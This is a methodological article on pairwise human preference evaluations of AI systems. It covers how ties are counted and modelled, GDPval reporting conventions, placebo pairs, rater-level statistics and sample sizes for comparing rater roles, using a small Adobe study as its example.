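In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured ties on five criteria. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant named a winner or a tie on each criterion.

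Participants called a tie in 65% of answers on "trust, ethics and safety" but in only 10% of answers on the overall winner. Most participants could therefore say which model they preferred even when they could not choose between the two on trust.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties on trust. The models may have become about equally safe, or the conversations may have given people nothing to judge. The second seems likely to explain many of the ties, because most participants were looking for information, often about health, sport or cooking, and a chat about a recipe rarely tests a model's ethics. But the form had only one tie button, so a participant who thought both models were safe gave the same answer as one who could not tell. Petrova and colleagues recommend using conversations designed to bring out the quality in question.

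Adobe's discoverability criterion could have the same problem. If no unfamiliar feature would help with a user's question, neither set of suggestions can do well on discoverability. A team can avoid some uninformative ties by choosing interactions where such a feature exists.

Ties also became more common with age. Ties on the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, and ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%. But every age group tied on communication style between 17% and 20% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness for a task, perhaps because they expect different things from AI. Older people may also have asked about different topics or been more willing to admit they had no preference.

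The age groups may not have compared the same models, either. An algorithm picked pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, separately for each demographic group. Tang and colleagues found that closely matched models did not produce many more draws on Arena, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters little. Still, a difference of 2.8 percentage points is small enough that such details could explain part of it.

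### One number for preference and one for ties

Net preference mixes two things, how strongly a rater favours one system and how readily the rater answers with a tie. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model separates them. Bradley and Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons without ties in 1952, and Davidson added ties in 1970. In the version that Petrova and colleagues use, the chances of the three answers are in these proportions:

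- new system wins: e^η
- baseline wins: e^(−η)
- tie: ν

Here η (eta) is the rater's preference, which is zero when the rater favours neither system and positive when the rater favours the new one, and ν (nu) is the tie propensity. Dividing each of the three proportions by their sum gives the probabilities.

With only two systems, anyone can solve the model by hand. Dividing the new system's wins by its losses leaves e^(2η), because the tie term plays no part. Multiplying the two proportions gives e^η × e^(−η) = 1, so the square root of wins times losses is the right yardstick for the number of ties:

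- preference: η = ½ × ln(wins / losses)
- tie propensity: ν = ties / √(wins × losses)

For E1 on usefulness, with 26 wins for the new system, 24 losses and eight ties:

- η = ½ × ln(26 / 24) = 0.04
- ν = 8 / √(26 × 24) = 8 / 24.98 = 0.32

In *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) interpret the tie propensity ν through the chance of a tie between two equally good systems, which is ν / (2 + ν). Their measure of preference is twice the one used here, but the tie propensity is the same. The table applies all this to the counts recovered earlier from Adobe's percentages, excluding "both bad" answers.

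| Rater | New / baseline / tie | Preference (η) | Tie propensity (ν) | Chance of a tie between equal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 26 / 24 / 8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 14% |
| E2 | 13 / 16 / 2 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 6% |
| P1 | 58 / 23 / 21 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 22% |
| P2 | 21 / 21 / 90 | 0.00 | 4.29 | 68% |

P2's tie propensity is more than seven times P1's, although they share a role. Comparing the criteria shows how far this depends on the person:

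| Tie propensity | E1 | E2 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 2.50 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Validity | 9.80 | 6.93 | 3.25 | 5.15 |
| Usefulness | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 4.29 |
| Diversity | 2.01 | 0.88 | 7.79 | 6.09 |
| Discoverability | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 4.60 |

P2 readily chose ties on every criterion. The other three raters rarely chose them on usefulness or discoverability but often did on validity. On diversity, P1 chose ties far more readily than either engineer. Petrova and colleagues estimate one tendency to choose ties for each criterion and apply it to every participant. That is reasonable for a ranking based on thousands of people, but it would misrepresent a small group like Adobe's, where one rater can supply more than half of the published ties.

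Some of these figures are very rough. E2 tied only twice on usefulness, and one more tie in place of a win would have raised the propensity by more than half. The model's perfect fit is also no evidence that the model is right. With two systems and one rater, it fits any set of answers perfectly, since it uses two numbers to describe three shares that add up to 100%.

In the model, ties are most likely when two systems are equally good, but the effect is weak. With a tie propensity of 1, equal systems tie 33% of the time. If one system wins three quarters of the decisive judgments, they still tie 30% of the time, which is about 9% less often. On Arena, Tang and colleagues found draws 4% to 11% less likely among the language models with the largest rating gaps, so their data do not contradict the model on this point.

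### When net preference misleads and when the model does

P1's net preference on usefulness was 34 points. According to the model, someone with P1's preference but P2's tie propensity would have a net preference of only 15 points. Comparing net preference rather than η would make P1 look more than twice as enthusiastic as this hypothetical rater, even though they differ only in how readily they tie.

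But guessing has the opposite effect. Suppose a rater prefers the new system in 20 comparisons out of 100, prefers the baseline in five, and sees no difference in the other 75. If the rater reports the ties, the result is 20 to 5. If the rater guesses on them, it is about 57.5 to 42.5. The net preference is 15 points in both cases, but η falls from 0.69 to 0.15.

So the better measure depends on what raters do when they see little difference. η is the fairer comparison if some raters withhold real but slight preferences, as the model assumes, while net preference is fairer if some guess. A team that has not measured guessing should report both and be wary of any conclusion that only one measure supports.

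### Four headlines from one set of answers

Studies also count ties differently, and the choice of rule can affect a result more than the difference between the systems does. Here are the usefulness judgments of Adobe's ten raters, counted under four common rules.

| Rule | New system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins out of all judgments | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Wins plus half of the ties | 52.9% | 45.3% |
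| Wins out of decisive judgments | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Wins plus all ties ("at least as good") | 70.5% | 62.9% |

A company could truthfully report that raters found its new suggestions at least as useful as the old ones 70.5% of the time. But raters also found the old suggestions at least as useful as the new ones 62.9% of the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because both include every tie, so the first means little without the second.

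The "at least as good" rule also gives higher scores on criteria where raters rarely see a difference. It gives the new system 85.2% on validity and 73.5% on discoverability, although the system led the baseline by 3.3 points on validity and 10.2 on discoverability. Ranking the criteria by this rule would make validity look like the greater success.

Counting only decisive judgments hides how often raters had no preference. A new system that wins 56 of 100 comparisons and loses the other 44 gets the same 56% as one that wins 56, loses 44 and ties 900. Users would hardly notice a switch to the second system.

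Another option, described in the market-research magazine Quirk's, is to divide the "no preference" answers between the products in proportion to the other answers. For Adobe's raters this gives 56.0% again. But calculating the margin of error from all 453 judgments instead of the 291 decisive ones reduces it from about 5.7 percentage points to 4.6. The result looks more precise, although the extra 162 judgments contain no information about which system is better.

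Counting a tie as half a win has some mathematical support. Firth and colleagues explain that Davidson's model can be fitted using only each system's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. The rule also keeps the gap between the systems at 7.6 points. But a reader who sees 52.9% cannot tell whether raters were sharply divided or mostly indifferent.

### How GDPval and its successors count ties

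GDPval has become a common measure of how well models do professional work, and its users follow several of these rules. The original paper's main result is that Claude Opus 4.1's work was better than or as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, which counts ties the same as wins. The paper's cost analysis counts a win only when the grader rated the model's work better than the expert's. Its measure of agreement between graders scores a tie as 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss.

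That last choice affects how to read the 71% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues report between human graders. A grader who called everything a tie would get at least half credit on every item. Two graders choosing among the three answers at random would score about 56% agreement.

OpenAI's announcements still use the more generous rule, which counts ties with wins. A table in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports "GDPval (wins or ties)" scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The label is clear, but because the score combines wins and ties, readers learn only that GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons. A model that tied every time would score 100% by this rule and 0% by a strict count of wins.

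The research group Epoch AI shows the strict win rate on its GDPval chart by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (2026) describes a version in which three AI judges compare models with one another on the 220 public GDPval tasks, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. Figures from these sources are therefore not comparable with one another, even though all are called GDPval.

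*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, and its treatment of ties affects that estimate. It credits a model with a GDPval task's full dollar value if the model's work wins or ties against the human expert's, and with nothing if it loses. The paper describes this as conservative about partial credit. That is true for losses, since much of GPT-5's losing work was usable, but the rule is generous about ties if some judges called a tie only because they could not decide.

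Counting ties as full wins makes sense for a question such as "could the model's work replace the expert's?", because work of equal quality would be enough. It makes less sense for Adobe's question, because a team that has spent months on a new system usually wants to know whether it is better, and a tie means that raters saw no overall improvement. Whatever rule a team chooses, it should publish how many times raters gave each answer so that readers can apply a different rule.

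### Better answer options

More specific options than a single tie button, such as Adobe's separate "both bad" option, can prevent much of this ambiguity. Raters used "both bad" seldom and unevenly. On discoverability, 11 of the 14 "both bad" answers came from the six raters whose individual results Shen and colleagues do not show. Without that option, these failures would have looked like satisfactory ties.

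An explicit "cannot tell" option records why a rater didn't choose. Letting people skip a comparison, as Scale AI does, loses that information because they may also skip when they are bored or in a hurry.

Asking how strong a preference is helps readers interpret votes for either side. According to an older version of the paired preference test standard from ASTM, an organisation that publishes test methods, such a test does not directly show how large a preference is or whether people perceive the samples as different. A scale like the one the physicians used adds the missing information about size. If most of a baseline's wins are "somewhat better", they may include many guesses, but if many are "much better", the new system probably has a real fault.

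Written reasons are more informative still, but they take time. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications and spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the justifications by topic to learn why models lost, which they could not have learned from the votes alone. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed instructions. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its layout, along with other improvements, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

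A cheaper method is to let raters name a winner or a tie first, then ask one short question about the answer. After a tie, a form like Adobe's could ask:

> **You did not choose a winner. Which reason fits best?**
> - Both sets would help me about equally
> - Neither set would help me
> - Each set is better in a different way
> - I see no real difference between the sets
> - I do not know enough to judge

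Raters who name a winner should get a follow-up question as long as the one for ties, such as how much better the winner is and why. If only ties lead to extra work, raters in a hurry will learn to pick a winner.

### Pairs in which neither system can be better

None of these options shows how often people name a winner when the two items don't differ. Food researchers have measured this by serving people two samples of the same product, called a placebo pair. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, consumers tasted potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and most reported a preference between identical samples even though they could have answered "no preference".

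Scoring each sample separately produced slightly fewer false preferences, and a six-point scale produced the fewest. The researchers attribute this to the scale having fewer categories, which makes two scores more likely to match. Replacing comparisons with scores may therefore hide false preferences without making people more careful.

Christensen, Ennis and colleagues point out in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that how often people state a preference between identical samples varies between products. A team comparing model outputs therefore cannot use a rate measured with potato chips. They developed statistical tests that compare answers about a real pair with answers about a placebo pair, instead of assuming that people without a preference will say so.

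Text needs a different kind of placebo, because anyone can see at a glance that two paragraphs are identical. A team has at least two options:

- **Trivial changes.** Show the same two suggested questions in each set, but in the opposite order. Neither set can be more useful, so a rater who names a winner is guessing or reacting to the order. Raters may notice the trick if they see it often.
- **Two outputs from the same system.** Run the baseline twice on the same input and compare the results. Raters will not notice anything odd. But one output may really be better than the other by chance, so this method overstates guessing.

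Suppose that Adobe had included pairs of the second kind and that its raters had named a winner on usefulness in 40% of them. (The figure is invented.) On the real pairs they named a winner 63.2% of the time. If they answered the real pairs without a meaningful difference in the same way as these placebo pairs, the share of real pairs with a meaningful difference would be:

(63.2% − 40%) / (100% − 40%) = 38.7%

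Chance would have produced a winner in 40% of the other 61.3% of pairs, which adds about 12.3 percentage points to each system's wins. Subtracting these leaves real wins of 23.1% for the new system and 15.5% for the baseline. The gap is still 7.6 points, but the team can now estimate that the new system makes things worse in 15.5% of pairs.

Such an estimate needs many placebo pairs. If a rater names a winner in 10 of 20 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Twenty pairs are enough to identify a rater who almost never declares a tie, but a precise correction requires pooling many raters, who may not all guess equally often.

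Placebo pairs cannot separate raters who notice a difference but do not care about it from raters who notice nothing. To separate them, the study *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* asks people without a preference a further question to test whether they can tell the samples apart. With text, a team could ask raters to describe the main difference between the two outputs. A marketer who can describe it and still answers "equally good" gives much better evidence of a tie than one who cannot.

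*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using placebo pairs to identify people who avoid the "no preference" answer and then removing them. This could harm a study of roles if few raters represent each role. Adobe, for example, published results for only two engineers, so removing one would leave a single person to represent the role. It is safer to keep everyone and report the result with and without the raters who never tied on placebo pairs, to see whether the conclusion changes.

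## Telling a role difference from a difference between individuals

One rater's choices can also determine whether two roles seem to differ. Shen and colleagues base their account of what engineers find useful on E2, who chose the baseline as more useful in 50% of comparisons. E2's choices could reflect an engineer's needs, E2's own taste, or chance.

### How clear is each rater's preference?

A sign test checks whether chance could explain a rater's uneven split. It leaves out ties and treats each remaining judgment as a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that a rater with no preference would split at least as unevenly as this one did. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of a preference.

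E2 chose the baseline 16 times and the new system 13 times. A fair coin tossed 29 times would split at least that unevenly about 71% of the time (p = 0.71).

| Rater | New / baseline on usefulness | New system's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 26 / 24 | 52% | 0.89 |
| E2 | 13 / 16 | 45% | 0.71 |
| P1 | 58 / 23 | 72% | below 0.001 |
| P2 | 21 / 21 | 50% | 1.00 |

Only P1 has a clear preference. E2 may have one too, but 29 judgments are too few to tell. In the long run, E2 could choose the new system anywhere from about 28% to 63% of the time.

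One product rater has a significant preference, but P2, the other product rater, does not, and neither engineer does. These individual results don't establish that the roles differ, because that requires a test of the difference between the roles.

### 202 judgments from four people

The obvious test pools the judgments by role. The new system won 39 of the engineers' 79 decisive judgments (49%) and 79 of the product staff's 123 (64%). A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which looks like evidence of a role difference.

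This test assumes that the 202 judgments are independent, as if 202 people had each made one. But P1 made 81 of the 123 product judgments, and P1's taste affects all 81. From another hundred of P1's judgments, Adobe would learn more about P1 but nothing about other marketers. Treating one person's repeated judgments as independent is a mistake called pseudoreplication, or false replication. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, warns that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of 1, not 20.

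A better test uses one number per rater. The engineers' shares are 52% and 45%, and the product raters' are 72% and 50%. The averages, 48% and 61%, differ by about 12 points, but a t-test on the four shares gives a p-value of about 0.4.

The two product raters, P1 and P2, differ by 22 points, and the test of proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that difference. So there is stronger evidence that these two people differ than that the roles do.

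A permutation test shows how little four raters can establish. If role made no difference, the labels "engineer" and "product" would be arbitrary, and any two of the four raters could have been the engineers. There are three ways to split the raters into pairs:

- E1 and E2 against P1 and P2 (the real roles): a gap of 12 points
- E1 and P2 against E2 and P1: 7 points
- E1 and P1 against E2 and P2: 14 points

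Any two of the four raters could be labeled "engineer", which makes six possible assignments. Four of them produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.67. Even if the real roles had produced the largest gap, the p-value would have been one third. This test could not have reached 0.05 however many judgments Adobe collected from these four people. With three raters per role the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and with four it is 0.03.

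### How often this mistake creates false findings

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used simulations to measure how often differences between raters are mistaken for differences between systems. They had 60 people rate summaries from five sources and estimated how much the raters differed in harshness and in which source they preferred. They then simulated studies with raters who varied in the same way but with systems that were equally good on average. A sound test would wrongly report a difference between systems in 5% of such studies. When three simulated raters judged everything, standard tests did so in about 40%. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about 8%.

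The same problem changed the conclusions of *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), in which three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. A conventional test over sentences found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test with the rater as the unit of analysis found none. A test with only three raters has little power, so the models may still differ, but the study cannot show which is better.

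A difference between groups of raters can also lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for differences between individuals. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed a dataset in which 262 raters scored how offensive Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. In the original kind of analysis, people aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the comparison age group, with a p-value far below 0.001. When the reanalysis allowed each rater a personal baseline, the estimated gap stayed at 0.30 points, but its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance, rose from 0.04 to 0.16, and the p-value rose to 0.06. Every other group effect that had been significant in that analysis also lost significance.

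So the correction shows how uncertain the gap was, usually without making it smaller. There may well be a real age difference in those ratings, just as there may be a real role difference at Adobe.

Getting the uncertainty right also increases the number of ratings a study needs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeatedly resampled real ratings to see how many a team would need to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In a dataset of social media comments, keeping track of which raters judged which batch raised the requirement from 500 ratings to 2,500 on several measures.

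### Leaving out one rater at a time

The quickest check is to remove each rater in turn and recount. Here are the decisive judgments of Adobe's four published raters, as new / baseline:

| Raters included | Usefulness | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 118 / 84 | 129 / 65 |
| Without E1 | 92 / 60 | 92 / 50 |
| Without E2 | 105 / 68 | 117 / 54 |
| Without P1 | 60 / 61 | 72 / 43 |
| Without P2 | 97 / 63 | 106 / 48 |

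As in the full group of ten, removing P1 eliminates the lead on usefulness. It also eliminates most of the gap between roles, because P2's share of 50% is only two percentage points above the engineers' average. On discoverability, the new system stays well ahead whichever rater is removed, although the six unpublished raters leaned toward the other system.

The roles hardly differ on discoverability. On average, the engineers favoured the new system in 62% of their decisive judgments and the product staff in 65%. E1 and P1 both favoured it in about 72%, while E2 and P2 did so in 52% and 58%. Each engineer was therefore closer to one of the product raters than to the other engineer.

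In the emoji study, removing one rater changed the winner in two out of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another. This was partly because one rater's scores rose by about a third of a point with each extra emoji, while another's barely changed. If a team had labelled those two people "engineer" and "marketer", it might have wrongly attributed a preference for longer answers to their professions.

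A team should not drop P1 just because the result depends on P1, since many marketers may judge outputs the same way. The team needs to recruit more marketers to find out whether they do.

### Giving both roles the same items

Even with more raters, the roles could appear to differ because raters in each role judged different interactions, as E2 and P1 may have done. Assigning items at random keeps these differences from favouring either role in the long run, but they still add noise. When engineers and marketers judge the same items, an easy win for the new system raises its score in both groups, so it has little effect on the gap between them.

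The simplest design has every rater judge every item, but this limits the number of items, so the result may depend on an unusual set of them. Steen and Markert instead divided 100 documents into 20 blocks of five. Three people judged each block, and nobody judged more than one. A study of roles could give each block to two engineers and two marketers, which would cover many more items while still allowing comparisons within and between roles.

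Steen and Markert advise against having several people judge the same summary if the aim is only to compare systems. In their simulations, giving each rater different documents made it possible to detect more real differences between systems with the same number of judgments. That advice does not suit a comparison of roles, because having raters judge the same items removes a source of noise and is necessary for measuring agreement.

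### Separating role, rater and item

Once enough people have judged the same items, a team can simply average each rater's judgments and compare the averages, as in the t-test above. This works well if everyone has judged about the same number of items. If they haven't, a mixed model uses the data more efficiently. For decisive judgments, it might look like this:

log-odds that the new system wins = overall preference + role effect + rater effect + item effect

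The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The team wants to estimate the role effect. The rater and item effects are random effects, meaning the model treats these raters and items as samples from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. If engineers differ greatly from one another, the estimate of the role effect becomes less certain.

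When raters score outputs one at a time, the statistical model needs a random intercept for how harsh each rater is overall and a random slope for which system the rater tends to favour. In a pairwise comparison, harshness cancels out because the same person judges both outputs, so the model needs only the rater's preference between systems. The model can also let the role effect vary from item to item, in case engineers and marketers disagree only about technical questions. If raters can declare ties, the model also needs a term for each rater's tendency to do so.

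Researchers can also keep the simpler analysis but cluster its standard errors by rater, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they directly tested the gap between writers and general readers. Clustering widens the margin of error according to how strongly each rater's answers are correlated with one another.

None of these methods can make up for having only two people per role. A mixed model has to estimate how much engineers vary, and two engineers provide very little information about that. The software may even estimate that they do not vary at all, which brings back the misleading p-value of 0.04. Clustered standard errors are also unreliable with so few raters, though the permutation test at least makes the problem obvious.

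### Agreement within and across roles

If role matters, two engineers should agree with each other more than an engineer agrees with a marketer. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this idea into a ratio, the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that group members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. An index above 1 means they agree more with one another, and an index below 1 means the label combines people who differ from each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels among the raters many times while keeping each person's answers together.

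They applied the index to 104 people who had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For age and gender groups, it ranged from 0.92 to 1.07, consistent with chance. Some narrower groups stood out, with an index of 1.26 for white men and 0.54 for Asian women. Grouping people by a single broad label can therefore miss differences that appear when labels are combined. Similarly, "engineer" may be too broad if engineers who manage data want something different from those who build campaigns.

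A high index can also come from dividing one small number by another. In a second dataset, one group of people over 50 had an index of 2.2, but its members' agreement was only 0.137 with one another and 0.061 with outsiders, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Teams should publish both agreement scores along with the index.

Both numbers need a correction for chance, as in kappa. If each of Adobe's raters had given the same mix of usefulness answers but assigned them to items at random, the two engineers would have agreed 38% of the time and the two product raters 26%, mainly because P2 chose "tie" so often. Raw agreement would therefore make the engineers seem more united even if the answers had been assigned at random.

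Agreement is a weak test for a difference in average preference. Suppose that engineers choose the new system in 44% of decisive judgments and product staff in 56%, whatever the item:

- two engineers agree: 0.44² + 0.56² = 50.7%
- an engineer and a product rater agree: 2 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 49.3%

A 12-point gap in preference produces a gap of only 1.4 points in agreement, so comparing average preferences is much more likely to detect the difference. But a team also needs to measure agreement, because averages can miss disagreement about individual items. For example, if engineers prefer the new system on technical questions and marketers prefer it on all the others, both roles may favour it equally often overall while disagreeing on most items.

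### How much a group label explains

Research on demographic groups suggests that a rater's group explains little about their individual answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets of subjective ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The raters' recorded characteristics accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their answers. Similar characteristics accounted for 72% of the variation in how Americans said they had voted for president, so they can explain much more in other kinds of data.

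Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found much the same in three sets of ratings of offensive language. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the differences between people who had judged the same text. Agreement rates for pairs of raters from the same group were within 3.1 percentage points of those for pairs from different groups.

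More detailed information about people can help explain their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding many facts about each person raised this to 28.6%, while knowing which person had answered did slightly better, at 31.7%. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that language models usually predicted a person's ratings better from that person's identity and past ratings than from demographic labels.

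There may still be a role difference worth knowing about. In the example above, with equal numbers of engineers and product staff, role explains only 1.4% of the variation in individual judgments, but the roles differ by 12 points on average. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' models, demographic information did little to improve predictions for individuals but improved predictions of group averages, because differences between individuals partly cancel out in an average.

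These studies are about demographics, mostly in judgments of offensive language. A job may matter more when people judge suggestions for their work, because it affects which features they use. But even with a strong role effect, individual tastes would still vary a lot within a role, so a team predicting one engineer's choices should look at that engineer's earlier choices before their job title.

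### How many raters per role

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) if two roles really differ by 12 points, about the gap in Adobe's data. It assumes that people in the same role typically differ from their role's average by 10 points (one standard deviation) and that each person makes 40 decisive judgments.

Each rater's share then varies for two reasons:

- differences between people: 10² = 100
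- chance in 40 judgments: 50² / 40 = 62.5

The total is 162.5. In the usual formula, 1.96 stands for the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 for 80% power:

raters per role = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 162.5 / 12² ≈ 17.7

So the team needs 18 engineers and 18 marketers, or about 19 of each for a t-test. More judgments per person reduce only the second source of variation.

| Decisive judgments per rater | Raters per role | Decisive judgments in total |
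|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 780 |
| 20 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 18 | 1,440 |
| 80 | 15 | 2,400 |
| Unlimited | 11 | Unlimited |

The requirement never falls below 11 people per role, however many items each person judges. Recruiting more people for shorter sessions takes fewer judgments in total, but each person has to learn the task first. When specialists are scarce, 40 decisive judgments per person may be a sensible compromise. If they name winners as often as Adobe's raters did on usefulness, each would need to make about 63 comparisons.

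The number of raters needed depends heavily on the assumed spread of 10 points. With a spread of 20 points, the team would need 51 raters per role. The estimate from the shares of Adobe's four raters is about 9 points after subtracting chance, but four people are far too few to make it reliable. A pilot with several people from each role would give a better estimate.

Experiments in psychology show the same limit. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates how many people a study needs to detect a 10% difference between groups in how they combine sight and sound. The number falls from 450 with one stimulus to 300 with two, but it takes 16 stimuli to reduce it to 205. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) simulated reaction-time experiments with a fixed total number of trials. For most effects, testing many participants on a few trials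 each gave more power than testing a few participants on many trials each. In the emoji study, Sadab and Sakhawat estimated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not produce one no matter how many sentences were used.

Advice differs on how to divide ratings among items when comparing language models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that a fixed budget can be better spent on fewer items with as many as 100 responses each, while *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends more items with one rating each. The best balance depends on whether raters or items vary more. For comparing roles, the number of raters in each role matters more than the number of ratings per item or in total, because a thousand items with one rating each could come from three engineers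 or three hundred.

Many teams will never find 18 engineers, but they can use the same formula to calculate and report the smallest gap their study could reliably detect. With six raters per role and 40 decisive judgments each, that gap is about 21 points. With two raters per role, the formula gives about 36 points, but it underestimates the gap for groups this small. A team that finds no significant gap with two engineers should say that it could have missed a large one.

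### Testing five criteria at once

Adobe's form had five criteria, which gave five chances to find a role difference. If role made no difference to the ratings and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Ratings on the five criteria overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

Here is the flawed pooled test from earlier, applied to every criterion:

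| Criterion | Engineers choosing new | Product staff choosing new | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 39 of 79 (49%) | 79 of 123 (64%) | 0.04 |
| Relatedness | 23 of 44 (52%) | 80 of 118 (68%) | 0.07 |
| Validity | 8 of 17 (47%) | 51 of 79 (65%) | 0.18 |
| Diversity | 32 of 51 (63%) | 27 of 54 (50%) | 0.19 |
| Discoverability | 49 of 75 (65%) | 80 of 119 (67%) | 0.79 |

Holm's method corrects for this by checking the p-values in order, starting with the smallest. With five tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / 5, or 0.01. If it is, the next has to be below 0.05 / 4, and so on until one fails. The smallest p-value here, for usefulness, is not below 0.01, so no criterion shows a significant role difference, even on a test that exaggerates the evidence.

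Correcting for multiple tests does not fix false replication. In the emoji study, 13 of the 19 significant differences between models remained significant after Holm's correction, but none did when Sadab and Sakhawat used the rater as the unit of analysis. A team has to choose the right unit first and then correct for the number of tests.

Holm's method can be too strict for exploring many groups. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those a study reports as significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues report their results with and without this correction. For example, the index of 1.14 for Latine raters was significant only without it.

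The best protection is to choose one main criterion before collecting ratings. The team can then test that criterion at 0.05 and treat results on the others as ideas for later studies. For Adobe, the natural choice would have been discoverability, the project's main aim. The two roles' pooled shares on that criterion differ by only two points. The plan should also state how the team will count ties, which raters it will exclude, and how large a gap would change its decision. Otherwise, the team could try several analyses and unintentionally keep the one with the most interesting result.

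If an unplanned pattern such as E2's preference for the baseline seems important, the team can make it the main question of a second study with new engineers. The idea came from E2's answers, so the team cannot also use those answers to test it.

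## Deciding what to release when roles disagree

Suppose a second study, with enough raters, confirms that engineers prefer the baseline on usefulness and marketers prefer the new system. The team would still have to choose what to release. It could use one pooled score, weight each role by its share of users, reject any change that harms a role by more than a set margin, or give each role its own version. The four raters whose answers Adobe published are too few to show that the roles differ, but their answers on usefulness can illustrate how these rules work.

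### One pooled score

A pooled score counts every judgment once, whoever made it. If the raters are a random sample of users and each judges about the same number of items, the pooled score estimates how often users prefer each system. Pooling uses all the data and avoids arguments about which role matters more.

Product teams rarely recruit raters at random. Adobe's four raters give the new system a pooled net preference of about +10 points, and the two engineers among them made 28% of the comparisons. The score therefore weights engineers as if they were 28% of users, only because those two people happened to complete that many comparisons.

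A pooled score near zero is also ambiguous, because both roles may be indifferent or they may have opposite preferences. The same problem can affect a team that checks an AI judge only against pooled human answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match a population's overall answers perfectly while reversing the answers of both groups within it. For example, if the groups are the same size and 80% of engineers and 20% of marketers prefer a system, a judge that predicts 20% for engineers and 80% for marketers still gets the average right.

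### Weighting each role by its share of users

A team can instead calculate a net preference for each role and weight it by that role's share of users. Petrova and colleagues used census figures in a similar way. The result depends less on who had time to rate, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them.

Pooling the judgments within each of Adobe's roles gives:

- engineers: (39 − 40) / 92 = −1.1 points
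- product staff: (79 − 44) / 236 = +14.8 points

The new system wins unless engineers make up more than 14.8 / (14.8 + 1.1), or about 93%, of users.

Raters who made more comparisons still count for more in these figures. E1 made 60 of the engineers' 92 comparisons, so E1's slight lean towards the new system counts almost twice as much as E2's preference for the baseline. P2, who had no overall preference, made 134 of the product staff's 236 comparisons and dilutes P1's strong preference. Counting each rater equally gives:

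- engineers: (3.3 − 9.4) / 2 = −3.0 points
- product staff: (34.3 + 0) / 2 = +17.2 points

The threshold falls to about 85%. Equal counting makes more sense here, because an engineer who rates twice as many items doesn't represent twice as many engineers. But neither threshold is reliable, as leaving out one rater at a time shows:

| Raters included | Engineers | Product staff | Baseline wins if engineers exceed |
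|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −3 | +17 | 85% of users |
| Without E1 | −9 | +17 | 65% of users |
| Without E2 | +3 | +17 | Never |
| Without P1 | −3 | 0 | 0% of users |
| Without P2 | −3 | +34 | 92% of users |

The team also has to decide whether to weight each role by its share of users or its share of questions. If engineers are 30% of users but ask 60% of the questions, they see 60% of the suggestions. The new system's weighted lead is 11 points by share of users and 5 by share of questions. Some people also do both jobs, especially in small companies, and the formula does not work for overlapping groups. Weighting by the kind of question asked would avoid assigning each person to one role.

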